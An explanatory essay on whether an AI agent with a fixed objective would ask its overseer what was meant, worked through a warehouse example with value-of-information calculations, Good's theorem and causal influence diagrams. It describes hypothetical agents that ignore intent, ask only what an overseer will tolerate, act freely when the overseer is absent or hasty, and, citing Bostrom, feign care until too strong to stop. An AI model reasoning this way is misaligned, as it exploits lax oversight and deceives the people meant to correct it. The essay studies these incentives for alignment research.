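# When an AI with a fixed objective would ask clarifying questions

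## The claim that a capable AI would ask what was meant

Much of the writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns the gap between what people tell a machine to do and what they want from it. In a typical story, someone gives a very capable AI system a simple order, and the system causes a catastrophe by following it literally. The forum essay *Why ASI Alignment Is Hard* calls this the Overly Literal Genie problem and gives the example of an AI that is asked to make people happy and wires up everybody's brain for pleasure. A common reply is that a machine clever enough to do that would also notice that the request was unclear and ask what was meant.

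The claim that a capable AI would ask what was meant may well be right for some kinds of AI system. It is much less certain for an agent (a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal) whose goal stays fixed regardless of what anyone tells it.

Suppose the manager of a small warehouse tells such an agent, which controls a few robots, to "clear the storeroom". The manager wants some broken furniture out of the way before a delivery, but the room also holds good stock and several years of tax records. "Clear" could mean emptying the room, tidying it, or opening a path to the back wall. The agent's builders gave it a single measure of success, the amount of floor space it clears. A new employee given the same order would probably ask about the tax records, and one might expect an AI at least as capable as that employee to ask too.

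The manager is the agent's *overseer*, a person who gives it instructions and can approve, stop or correct what it does. A *clarifying question* is a question the agent asks an overseer, before acting, about how to carry out an instruction. The *intended meaning* of an instruction is what the overseer wanted done when giving it. Here, the manager wanted the furniture removed.

### Two premises about knowledge and one about motive

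Written out in steps, the argument for expecting a question is short:

1. A capable AI knows that the instruction is ambiguous.
2. It knows that asking the overseer would settle the matter.
3. An agent that knows both of these things will ask.

The very capable AIs in these stories would presumably know that their instructions were ambiguous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had imagined an AI that learns to recognize smiling human faces as a sign of happiness and, once it is powerful enough, fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In 2006, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard objected that this AI would have to be intelligent enough to control a galaxy and yet too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes their exchange at some length. Hibbard's objection is a good one against any story in which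 the AI confuses the two. An AI that can tell a cartoon from a happy person can presumably also tell that "clear the storeroom" has several readings. But the ability to tell two things apart doesn't determine which one the AI will try to produce.

The claim that asking would settle the matter is a little more doubtful, because the overseer may not have an answer. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports that people often don't know what goals to give AI systems because they don't know what they really want. The AI scientist Dorsa Sadigh gives the example of asking people on the street what their autonomous car should do. They would say "collision avoidance", but a car could avoid collisions by never leaving the garage. The warehouse manager may never have thought about the tax records either. This qualifies the argument more than it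 refutes it, because a question can prompt the manager to decide, and the argument would still work with the weaker premise that asking would tell the AI something useful it doesn't yet know.

The last step of the argument, that the AI would ask, does not follow from the two earlier premises, which describe only what the AI believes. The AI also needs some reason to want the answer. Nobody mentions this reason in the case of the new employee because it is so familiar. Employees want to keep their jobs, to avoid a row, and often simply to be helpful. When a machine takes the employee's place in the example, people naturally assume it has these motives as well as the employee's competence.

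In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the general argument against carrying them over. His orthogonality thesis holds that, with some minor exceptions, a mind of any level of intelligence could have any final goal. An AI could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on a particular beach. The thesis gets some support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but it does not depend on that view. Even if certain beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, an agent with a strong enough standing desire for something else could act on that desire instead.

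By "intelligence", Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is less than some philosophers mean by "rationality". An agent that knows what its overseer meant and doesn't care may be irrational, but it can still be intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit argued that this preference is irrational. Perhaps it is, but the man could still be an excellent planner, and an agent that ignored its overseer's meaning could still be extremely good at clearing floors.

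The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. It implies that a capable AI won't necessarily ask what was meant, but it gives no estimate of how often the machines people actually build will lack the motive to ask.

### Loosemore's checking code

Richard Loosemore proposes, roughly, building in the motive to ask what was meant. In a 2014 paper, he argues against a family of AI disaster stories, including the one in the paper's title, in which a machine whose goal is human pleasure puts everybody on a dopamine drip. Yudkowsky had complained that people who find such stories absurd are imagining a ghost in the machine, an agent with good sense of its own that reads its code as a set of instructions and corrects the programmers' mistakes.

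Loosemore answers that nobody needs a ghost, because another part of the program, which he calls the checking code, could compare the AI's motivation code with what the programmers said they intended. If the AI concluded that it should build a smiley shape into every molecule in the universe, the checking code would interrupt before it could start. In the monologue Loosemore writes for the machine, this interruption includes the line "I am supposed to check with the programmers first". The AI then checks, and the programmers say no. Yudkowsky had already called such a check an extremely good idea, but he and Loosemore disagree about whether an AI might get around it by rewiring the programmers to say yes.

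*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, changes the proposal slightly. In this version, the checking code runs at any hint of a mismatch between what the AI plans to do and what the programmers *now* say they intended, and it has final authority over every plan. This better supports the claim that the AI would ask, because a program has to hear from people to compare its plans with what they say now, whereas it could compare its goals with a stored statement of intentions without asking anyone.

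This proposal seems sensible as engineering. There is no obvious reason why a designer couldn't include a component that stops the machine and consults somebody, and if the component worked, the storeroom agent would ask about the tax records. But the agent would ask only because its builders installed that component. Without it, the agent would have the same knowledge and would clear the floor space without asking. So the proposal supports the claim that an AI will ask if someone successfully builds it to, which is much weaker than the claim that an AI will ask if it is clever enough.

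Loosemore also makes the stronger claim. He predicts that even a badly designed AI would move the checking code to the most secure place it could, because it would know that its own reasoning can go wrong. This is a separate argument, based on the AI's fallibility, and it would have to explain the AI's motive without relying on the designers' foresight.

A commenter on the longer essay imagined programmers writing code that maximizes benevolence as defined by a formula, B001. The AI later works out that people would have preferred a different formula, B002. The commenter asked why a machine that maximizes B001 would switch. Similarly, if knowing that people prefer B002 doesn't help the machine maximize B001, it has no reason to ask a clarifying question that would reveal only that preference.

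A reply defending the essay compares an AI whose builders never tried to give it empathy to a bridge whose builders never tried to use materials that could hold a person's weight. It argues that anyone can design a failure, so the interesting case is one where the designers do their best. That is a fair demand to make of the disaster stories, which usually do assume well-meaning designers. But the reply also concedes that designers have to build empathy into an AI, just as they have to choose strong materials for a bridge, because being advanced is not enough in either case.

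The manager also cannot supply the missing motive by adding a few words to the order. An agent that hears "clear the storeroom, and do it the way I mean" learns a little more about the manager, but it still measures success by floor space.

### Understanding and caring

The argument for asking conflates *understanding* what people want, which means having accurate beliefs about it, with *caring* about it, which means having those wants as one's own goals. Caring in this sense doesn't require feelings. A thermostat "cares" about temperature if its actions serve to control it.

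This distinction recurs in replies to the idea that intelligence will solve the problem. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a doctoral thesis, addresses the reaction that a smart enough AI would know what we wanted it to do. It agrees that an intelligent AI might correctly predict that people would disapprove of an outcome, but says the AI still would not do what people want unless its goals match human values. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum reply to Loosemore, applies the same thought to the dopamine drip. On its account of Yudkowsky's view, the AI understands the programmers' protests and knows that they now regard its goal as a mistake. "It just won't care", because its program is to make people happy and contains nothing about doing what the programmers desire.

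For the same reason, the AI need not be making an error that it would want to correct if it asked. *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that wants only to make cubes. Humans would see its whole existence as a mistake. They could probably talk a person out of such a pursuit by appealing to meaning or happiness, but the AI isn't looking for either, and it is making no mistake by its own measure.

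The agent in the storeroom may understand that the manager only wants the furniture moved. It then has nothing to ask about, and it may empty the room anyway. If the agent doesn't understand this, it could ask, but nothing so far gives it a reason to. Greater intelligence doesn't help in either case, because it would only make the agent better at guessing what the manager meant.

An agent that doesn't care what people meant may still ask them. Lukas Gloor, a researcher who writes on the long-term risks of AI, describes an AI whose sole objective is to minimize spam email. He argues that it may fully understand people's moral objections to its plans but would have no motive to think them through. Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, calls this inaccurate. Any agent with a goal has reason to think about what people believe and how they will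 react, because their reactions affect how well it can pursue that goal. Humans study their opponents' opinions for the same reason. Vinding adds that even a more intelligent agent would have this reason, so long as its information and its ability to predict the future are imperfect.

Vinding's point supplies the motive that the argument was missing, although he does not say that the agent would ask questions. An agent that does not care what anyone meant can still have a reason to ask, but only when the answer helps with its own goal.

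### What a fixed objective leaves open

An agent has a *fixed objective* if new information can change its beliefs and plans but not its measure of success. Bostrom similarly distinguishes final goals, which an agent normally has reason to preserve, from subgoals, which any intelligent agent will routinely revise as it learns more. The storeroom agent might begin by stacking boxes in the corridor to free floor space, then switch to loading a van for the same purpose when it learns that the corridor is a fire exit.

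People disagree about whether anyone will build a powerful AI with a fixed objective. Vinding thinks it would be extremely difficult to make all of a competent machine's abilities serve one goal, and Loosemore thinks the rigid, logic-based designs he associates with the disaster stories will never reach human intelligence. They may be right, but the fixed-objective agent is still a useful test. It has no built-in wish to do what people mean, so any reason to expect it to ask has to come from its capability alone.

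An agent can be certain of its objective and still be uncertain about nearly everything else. The storeroom agent may not know whether the shelves are bolted to the wall, who has the key to the loading bay, or when the van is free. The manager could tell it, and each answer could help it clear more floor by the evening. It might therefore ask questions all morning, and it would look conscientious to anyone watching.

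The agent may also want to know how the manager will react. *Acceptance* means whether the overseer will let a given action go ahead, and it can differ from intended meaning in both directions. The manager might allow the old carpet to be taken even though the order was never meant to include it. Or the manager might have meant all the broken furniture to go, but call a halt on seeing a favourite chair carried to the van. A halt would leave an agent that counts floor space with less of it, so the agent has reason to find out in advance what would cause one, and might sensibly ask, "Shall I take the tax records too?" The new employee would use the same words, and the manager could not tell from them alone whether the speaker wanted to know what the order meant or only what the manager would allow.

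## How an agent with a fixed objective decides whether a question is worth asking

An agent that values only floor space will ask the manager a question when it expects to gain more floor space from the answer than it loses by asking. It can calculate whether this is the case if it has some figures for the storeroom.

Suppose the agent can deal with the boxes in the room in two ways. It can throw them out, which clears 100 square metres if the manager lets it finish, or move them to the garage, which clears only 60 because the garage is too small to hold them all. The manager sees everything the robots do and never objects to moving boxes to the garage, but the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the manager will object to throwing them out. If that happens, the manager will halt the robots for the day when they have cleared only 10 square metres.

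The *expected value* of an action is the average of its possible results, weighted by how probable each one is. Throwing the boxes out without asking has an expected value of 55 square metres, halfway between 100 and 10. Moving them to the garage is worth 60 for certain, so an agent that cannot ask will move them.

Now suppose the agent can ask, "May I throw these out?", and rely on the reply. If the reply is yes, it throws the boxes out and clears 100 square metres, and if the reply is no, it moves them and clears 60. The two replies are equally likely, so asking first has an expected value of 80 square metres. That is 20 more than the agent could expect without asking, so the question is worth 20 square metres to it.

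| | If the manager would allow discarding | If the manager would object | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard without asking | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Move to the garage without asking | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Ask, then choose | 100 | 60 | 80 |

The agent compares those 20 square metres with what it would lose by asking. If the robots have to stand idle until the manager replies, and could have cleared 5 square metres in that time, asking is still worthwhile. If the manager is out until the evening and waiting would lose 25 square metres, the agent starts carrying boxes to the garage without asking.

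### The value of information

Decision theorists call the quantity in this example the *value of information*. It is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the expected value of the best action now:

V = Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

Here, a is any action open to the agent, and e is any answer it might hear. P(e) is the probability, before asking, of hearing e. U(a) is the action's score on the agent's own objective, which in the storeroom example is the number of square metres cleared. E[U(a)] is the expected score given what the agent believes now, and E[U(a) | e] is the expected score given answer e as well. "Max" picks the action with the highest expected score, and Σ adds up the results for all possible answers. In the storeroom, the part before the minus sign is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60, or 80, and the part after it is 60.

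The agent asks its question if V is greater than what the agent would lose by asking, measured in the same units. Some developers of current AI assistants use versions of this calculation to decide when their systems should ask the user a question.

Because the agent's objective is fixed, U is the same whichever answer the agent hears. The formula has no separate term for the manager's wishes, so they affect V only if they affect how much floor ends up clear.

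The idea of the value of information is older than AI. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces its definition to several people who reached it independently, including Frank Ramsey, who never published it, and Janina Hosiasson, who published it in 1931. Most philosophers learned it from a later paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, argues that philosophers have neglected Hosiasson's paper.

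### Good's theorem

In 1967, Good proved that free information never lowers an agent's expected *utility* (its score by its own measure), so V is never below zero. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, paraphrase this as "look before you leap if looking is free". They count looking as free only if the agent gives up nothing to do it, including time and other opportunities.

The proof is short. Suppose the agent would choose the garage if it had to act now. The garage will still be available after it hears the manager's answer, so it will switch to something else only if the answer makes the alternative look better. Whatever the manager replies, then, the agent's choice has at least as high an expected utility as the garage would have had after that reply. This remains true when we average over the possible replies, and the average for the garage is simply what the agent expects from the garage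 now. In symbols:

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · E[U(a) | e] = maxₐ E[U(a)]

Ahmed and Salow compare acting without asking and asking first to two ways of setting taxes. A government that wants to maximize total income could pick the best single tax regime for the whole United States or the best regime for each state. The state-by-state policy must do at least as well, because each state gets either the national regime or one that suits it better. Similarly, an agent that asks first can choose a different action for each answer, while an agent that doesn't ask must choose one action whatever the answer would have been.

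Good's result concerns what the agent can expect, so it allows for bad luck, such as a true answer that misleads. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth describes the result as showing that learning cannot make an agent *foreseeably* worse off.

The proof also needs assumptions that Skyrms spells out in *The Value of Knowledge*. The agent must maximize expected utility. It must be certain that it will revise its beliefs by *conditionalization*, which means that when it hears an answer, it adopts the probabilities it had already assigned on the supposition that it would hear that answer. Learning must not change the available options or their payoffs.

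To illustrate the last of these, Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment, and lights it to make sure that it is dry. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the more everyday case of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who would do well to refuse a free summary of the novel's plot because knowing who did it would spoil the book. A question that prompted the manager to lock the storeroom would also break the assumption.

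### When an agent might refuse a free answer

Philosophers have found several kinds of agent that can reasonably turn down free information. One kind follows Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted* version of expected utility, which lets it give extra weight to the worst outcomes. According to *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), such an agent sometimes avoids information because it gives extra weight to the risk that the evidence will mislead it.

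Other agents have *imprecise credences*, meaning they hold a range of probabilities for some claims instead of a single number. *Trust the Evidence* (Molinari, 2023) uses a puzzle about a painted coin to show what can go wrong. Jack has a fair coin and knows whether some claim, A, is true. If A is true, he paints "A" on heads and "not A" on tails. If A is false, he swaps them. You know nothing about A, so your probability for it covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

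Before the toss, heads has a probability of one half, so a bet that wins $100 on heads and loses $90 on tails looks good. Suppose you then watch the coin land with "A" facing up. It has landed heads only if A is true, so your probability for heads now covers the whole range, as your probability for A does, and you no longer know whether to bet. The same happens if "not A" comes up. Molinari concludes that, on a common rule for choosing with imprecise probabilities, you may pay a small sum not to look.

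In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele show more generally that Good's theorem does not extend to imprecise beliefs. But Molinari reports their further finding that, on one version of that rule, accepting the free evidence is always permissible as well. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) considers an agent that judges its plans by their worst case. Free information can have negative value for this agent if it must act on what it learns, but not if it can adopt a plan that ignores the information.

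An agent can also doubt its own ability to update its beliefs. Neth imagines that Ann is about to see the first of two tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and can then bet on the second. If the first toss lands heads, she should become two-thirds confident that the next will too, which gives a $1 bet on heads an expected value of about 33 cents. But she suspects that she might overreact, become 90% confident, and take a larger bet that wins $2 or loses $10. By her current probabilities, that bet has an expected value of minus $2. If she thinks the chance of overreacting is more than one in seven, she does better to bet without looking.

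This last exception probably matters most for AI. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, and Neth points out that any physical system can malfunction. He argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would realize this and so be uncertain that it will update correctly.

None of these exceptions supports the claim that a capable AI would ask, because each gives the agent a reason to refuse a free answer. They also seem unlikely to matter much in the storeroom, where the agent hears a plain yes or no and can hardly misjudge what to do next, so Good's theorem is an adequate guide there. But even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a free question does no harm, and the question may still not help.

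### When the answer would make no difference

Suppose the manager is away for the week and has no way to stop the robots. Throwing the boxes out will now clear 100 square metres whether or not the manager would have approved, so the agent would throw them out whatever the manager answered. The expected value of the best action is 100 with or without the answer, which means the question is worth nothing, and the robots won't ask it if asking takes even a minute.

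The agent still assigns a 50% chance to the manager objecting. The question was worth 20 square metres only because the manager could stop the robots, so it has no value now that the manager can't.

Skyrms identifies the two cases in which a free observation has no value to an agent that meets Good's assumptions. Either the agent is already certain what it will observe, or it would do the same thing whatever it observed. The storeroom agent with an absent manager is in the second case, so it could be deeply unsure what the manager wants and still have no use for the answer.

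An overseer can have some power to intervene and still not be worth asking. For example, the manager might be in the building but slow to notice things, so that the robots would clear 70 square metres before anyone stopped them. Even if the manager said no, throwing the boxes out would clear 70 square metres and using the garage would clear only 60. The agent would throw them out anyway, so asking would again be worth nothing. The answer matters only if an objection would make throwing the boxes out worse than the agent's next best option.

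An agent also has little reason to find out whether it could get away with a risky plan if it has a safe plan that is nearly as good. In the earlier example, the manager stops the robots at 10 square metres. If the garage were bigger, so that moving the boxes there cleared 95, the agent could count on 95 without asking. Asking would raise this only to 97.5, so the question would be worth 2.5. The manager would presumably be happy for the agent not to ask, since the boxes would end up in the garage.

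### How better prediction makes asking less valuable

So far, the agent has been only 50% sure that it is allowed to throw the boxes out. Now suppose it has watched the manager for months and is 95% sure. Throwing them out without asking has an expected value of 95.5 square metres (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 10), and asking first has an expected value of 98 (0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 60). Asking now adds 2.5 square metres, compared with 20 before.

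| Probability that the manager allows discarding | Best expected value without asking | Expected value of asking first | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| 50% | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 80% | 82 | 92 | 10 |
| 95% | 95.5 | 98 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 99.1 | 99.6 | 0.5 |

The value also falls when the agent is nearly sure of a refusal. If the probability of permission is 5%, the agent would use the garage without asking, so asking helps only in the unlikely case that permission is granted. The question is worth most, about 22 square metres, when the probability of permission is five in nine, because the agent is then indifferent between its two plans.

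If asking takes up 3 square metres' worth of the robots' time, the agent will ask only when it puts the chance of permission between 7.5% and 94%. The agent that is 95% sure of permission is just outside this range, so it throws the boxes out without asking. One time in twenty, it will throw out stock and tax records that the manager wanted to keep.

To this agent, watching the manager and asking the manager are two ways of getting the same information. Suppose the agent with a 50% guess can read the manager's old emails before it decides. It expects the emails to leave it either 95% sure of permission or 95% sure of refusal, with equal probability. In the first case it will throw the boxes out, for an expected 95.5 square metres, and in the second it will use the garage, for 60. Reading the emails therefore raises its expected value from 60 to 77.75, a gain of 17.75 out of the 20 square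 metres that the question was worth. Asking afterwards would add only 2.25 on average.

The same holds for any free evidence about how the manager will react. If the agent asks, it expects to clear 80 square metres, whether or not it has read the emails first. Good's theorem implies that if it doesn't ask, reading them can't lower the area it expects to clear. So the advantage of asking can't grow, on average, as the agent learns more.

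The value of asking can grow in a particular case. An agent that was 95% sure it had permission might find an angry email about an employee who once threw out old stock, and its confidence might drop to 60%. The question would then be worth 20 square metres again. But the agent can't expect its confidence to drop, because if it did, it should already have been less than 95% sure.

Agents that do care what people want also gain less from asking as they become more certain of what that is. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) model a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, or show the human its plan and wait to see whether the human switches it off. If the human is rational, the robot never loses by waiting, a result they compare to the theorem about free information. But their plots show that the benefit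 of waiting falls to zero as the robot's uncertainty does.

Neth considers a similar robot, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to her from −40 to 60, booking it outright has an expected value of 10, while checking with her first has an expected value of 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90% sure that she would like the hotel, and the expected values are 40 and 40.5, so the benefit of checking drops from 8 to 0.5. *updated deference*, an article on the forum LessWrong, extends this reasoning. It argues that an AI unsure of its ideal goal could learn about it by observing people, and that once it had learned all it could, it would have no further reason to defer to them.

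A confident agent may still ask when a mistake would lose it a lot. Suppose a manager who had to stop the robots would also keep them switched off for months, losing the agent another 1,000 square metres. At 95% confidence, throwing the boxes out without asking would then have an expected value of only 45.5. If it couldn't ask, the agent would fall back on the garage, so the question would be worth 38. A very good predictor might therefore ask quite often about actions that could get it shut down. But only losses in the agent's own measure count, so the question would be worth no more even if losing the tax records could ruin the manager.

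Prediction is also never perfect. The storeroom agent might keep asking when the van is free long after it has stopped asking about the boxes, because the van's timetable is harder to predict.

This is a problem for the claim that a capable AI would ask what was meant. The claim relies on the AI being intelligent enough to understand what people want, but the better it understands that, the less it learns by asking. In the storeroom, the agent with the most reason to ask about the boxes is the one that can only guess the manager's answer. An agent as perceptive as the AIs in the disaster stories would usually know the answer already.

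## Asking what was meant and asking what will be accepted

When an agent asks the manager a question, it can ask what the manager meant ("What did you mean by 'clear'?") or what the manager will accept ("Would you object if I threw the boxes out?"). If the agent's objective doesn't mention the manager's intentions, it will usually prefer to ask what the manager will accept, because what the manager meant affects its score only by affecting what the manager does.

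Bostrom made a similar point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that John Danaher quotes on the website of the think tank IEET. An AI whose final goal is something other than doing what we meant, he wrote, "will care about what we meant only instrumentally". It might find out what its programmers meant so that it can pretend to care about their intentions until it is too strong for them to stop. So knowing what was meant can be useful to such an AI, and how useful depends on what else it can find out.

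What a user means and what will be accepted can also differ in ordinary use. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the interviewee didn't want. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, propose a formal model in which an AI assistant keeps its estimate of the user's goals separate from a record of what the user has verifiably permitted. In this model, the assistant can ask a question either to learn a goal or to get authorization.

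### Drawing the problem as a causal influence diagram

A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of a decision problem whose arrows show what causes what. Its nodes are the agent's decisions, the payoffs it tries to maximize, and chance events or facts about the world. An arrow from a fact to a decision means the agent knows that fact when it decides. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to work out what an agent has reason to learn or influence, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to study whether people can get an AI to reveal what it knows.

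The main chain in the storeroom is:

intended meaning → acceptance → intervention → floor cleared

What the manager meant affects whether the manager would accept the robots throwing the boxes out. That affects whether the manager stops the robots, which affects how much floor they clear. The agent's decision also has an arrow to whether the manager stops the robots, because the manager never objects to using the garage. It has another arrow to how much floor they clear, because the garage is too small for all the boxes. There is no direct arrow from what the manager meant to how much floor they clear, because the agent's builders left the manager's intentions out of its objective.

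Acceptance in this diagram means that the manager *would* let the robots continue if they started throwing boxes out. The agent's decision doesn't change whether this is true, so the agent can learn it in advance. Whether the manager actually intervenes depends on what the agent does, so the agent can't observe it before deciding. The method of Everitt and colleagues applies only to facts that the decision doesn't affect.

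Their criterion is that such a fact can have value of information only if it remains connected to a payoff the decision affects, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. In symbols, a fact X has no value if

X ⊥ U_D | D, O

Here U_D stands for the payoffs that the decision D affects, O for the agent's other observations, and ⊥ for "is separated from".

This kind of separation is called *d-separation*, and it depends on whether any path between two nodes is open. If A causes B and B causes C, or if B is a common cause of A and C, the path from A to C is open until the agent learns B. If B is a common effect of A and C, the path is closed until the agent learns B or something that B causes. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an alarm that either a burglar or a small earthquake can set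 off. News of an earthquake normally doesn't change how likely a burglar is, but if your alarm has just gone off, it makes a burglar less likely.

Suppose the storeroom agent knows nothing about the manager. The path from meaning to floor cleared runs through acceptance and intervention. The agent has observed neither, so the path is open and learning what the manager meant can have value. If the agent learns whether the manager would accept disposal, the path closes, and learning what the manager meant has no value to the agent, whatever numbers we put in the diagram. But an agent that already knows what the manager meant may still gain from learning about acceptance, because the path from acceptance to floor cleared doesn't run through meaning.

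A 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues describes a similar case, in which an AI system uses the step count from a fitness tracker to recommend how many calories someone should eat. Information about the tracker's designer might help the system judge how far to trust the step count, but it adds nothing if the system already knows everything about the tracker's firmware. Likewise, information about what a manager meant might help an AI predict what will be accepted, but it adds nothing if the AI already knows what will be accepted.

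Everitt and colleagues proved that no better test is possible from the graph alone, because wherever a path is open, some set of numbers gives the fact a positive value. Their proof covers only a single decision, but *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) extends the result to agents that make several. An open path doesn't guarantee that the fact has value in a particular case. They also note that the diagrams can't compare the strength of different incentives, so we need numbers to find out which question the storeroom agent would rather ask.

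### What the two questions are worth

As before, the agent clears 100 square metres if it throws the boxes out and the manager allows it, 10 if the manager objects, and 60 if it uses the garage. It still thinks there is a 50% chance the manager will object, but now it also has some idea why.

The agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the manager meant to keep the boxes and a 30% chance that the manager meant to get rid of them. A manager who meant to get rid of them would obviously let the robots do it. A manager who meant to keep them might let it pass too, perhaps because stopping the robots is too much trouble. The agent puts the chance of that at 2 in 7, which gives these probabilities:

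| What the manager meant | Would allow disposal | Would object |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the boxes | 20% | 50% |
| Get rid of the boxes | 30% | 0% |

Suppose the agent asks, "What did you mean?" and the manager answers honestly and accurately. If the answer is "get rid of them", the agent throws the boxes out and clears 100 square metres. If the answer is "keep them", throwing them out has an expected value of only about 36 (2/7 × 100 + 5/7 × 10), so the agent uses the garage and clears 60. On average it clears 72 (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60), which is 12 more than the 60 it could expect without asking.

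"Would you object?" is still worth 20. The difference of 8 comes from the managers who meant to keep the boxes but would let them go. With these managers, who make up 20% of cases, an agent that asks only about meaning uses the garage and clears 60 square metres when it could have cleared 100.

The order of the questions also matters. Once an agent has asked what the manager will accept, it gains nothing by asking what the manager meant. If it asks what was meant first and hears that the manager wants to keep the boxes, it would gain about 11 square metres by then asking whether the manager would actually stop it from throwing them out. Most managers would rightly find that follow-up alarming.

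### An agent that is scored on what was meant

Suppose the builders had instead given the agent a fixed objective under which it scores 1 if it handles the boxes as the manager meant and 0 otherwise. The answers it hears still don't change the objective, but the objective now refers to the manager's intention.

This agent's diagram has an arrow directly from intended meaning to the payoff, but none from intervention to the payoff. Acceptance is connected to the payoff only because meaning causes both. So acceptance can be a useful clue to meaning, but it has no value once the agent knows what the manager meant.

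If this agent asks nothing, it uses the garage and has a 70% chance of being right. If it asks what the manager meant, it is always right, so that question is worth 0.3. It could instead ask whether the manager would object to throwing the boxes out, and the two answers are equally likely. If the manager would object, the manager must have meant to keep the boxes, so the agent uses the garage and scores 1. If the manager wouldn't object, there is a 60% chance that the manager meant to get rid of them, so the agent throws them out and scores 0.6 on average. Its expected score is therefore 0.8, and this question is worth 0.1.

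| | Expected floor cleared (agent scored on floor space) | Expected score (agent scored on meaning) |
|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing | 60 | 0.7 |
| Ask what the manager meant | 72 | 1.0 |
| Ask whether the manager would object | 80 | 0.8 |
| Ask both | 80 | 1.0 |

The units differ, so values can be compared only within a column. The two agents have identical beliefs about the manager, yet they rank the questions in opposite orders. If each could ask only one question, an observer who knew those beliefs could tell the agents apart. Follow-up questions would also help, because once the manager says "I wouldn't object", the floor-space agent has nothing more to ask about the boxes, while the other agent still has reason to ask what the manager meant.

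The questions an agent asks can reveal much more about its objective than how it uses information it already has. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues compare two imaginary universities that both consider applicants' choice of department when deciding whom to admit. One is trying to fill each department with the right number of students. The other is covertly trying to change the balance of men and women, and uses department as a proxy for gender. Both use the same data, but only the second has a reason to find out an applicant's gender.

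### An overseer who accepts only what they meant

Some managers would always object to disposal if they had meant to keep the boxes. With such a manager, the chance of an objection rises to 70%, and the two questions become equivalent. Each is worth 12 square metres to the floor-space agent and 0.3 to the agent scored on meaning. Both agents throw the boxes out if the manager meant to get rid of them, and both use the garage otherwise. An observer couldn't tell the agents apart by which question they asked or what they did next.

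This is the best case for the claim that a capable AI would ask what was meant. It may also describe many small jobs in which someone watches closely and is fussy about the result. But the floor-space agent behaves well here only because the manager is strict and able to stop it.

When the manager is away for the week, neither question is worth anything to the floor-space agent, but learning what the manager meant is still worth 0.3 to the other agent. So the two agents will behave differently that week, provided they believe the manager is away. Some experiments on AI models use a related idea and make a grader's wishes differ from a user's.

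### Hasty and misinformed overseers

At the other extreme, suppose the manager barely looks at what the robots are doing and would let disposal pass 90% of the time even after meaning to keep the boxes. The overall chance of permission is then 93%, and throwing the boxes out without asking has an expected value of 93.7 square metres. Hearing "I meant to keep them" would lower that value only to 91, which is still far better than the garage. The floor-space agent would throw the boxes out whatever the manager meant, so the question about meaning is worth nothing to it, while the question about acceptance is worth 3.5 square metres.

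The question about acceptance is worth nothing to the agent scored on meaning. Even if the manager wouldn't object, there is a 68% chance that the manager meant to keep the boxes, so this agent uses the garage whatever the answer. The question about meaning is still worth 0.3 to it. With a hasty overseer, then, each agent benefits from a different one of the two questions and gains nothing from the other.

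Real overseers are often hasty. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people who use the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands. But when Anthropic swapped one request for a clearly dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

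In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue more than preference.

Claude Code's permission requests come from the software's settings, so they aren't evidence about what an AI would choose to ask. They do show how little an agent interested only in acceptance might learn by asking. With the storeroom's payoffs, a question to a manager who says yes 97% of the time is worth only 1.5 square metres. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, and at that rate asking would be worth 19.5 square metres.

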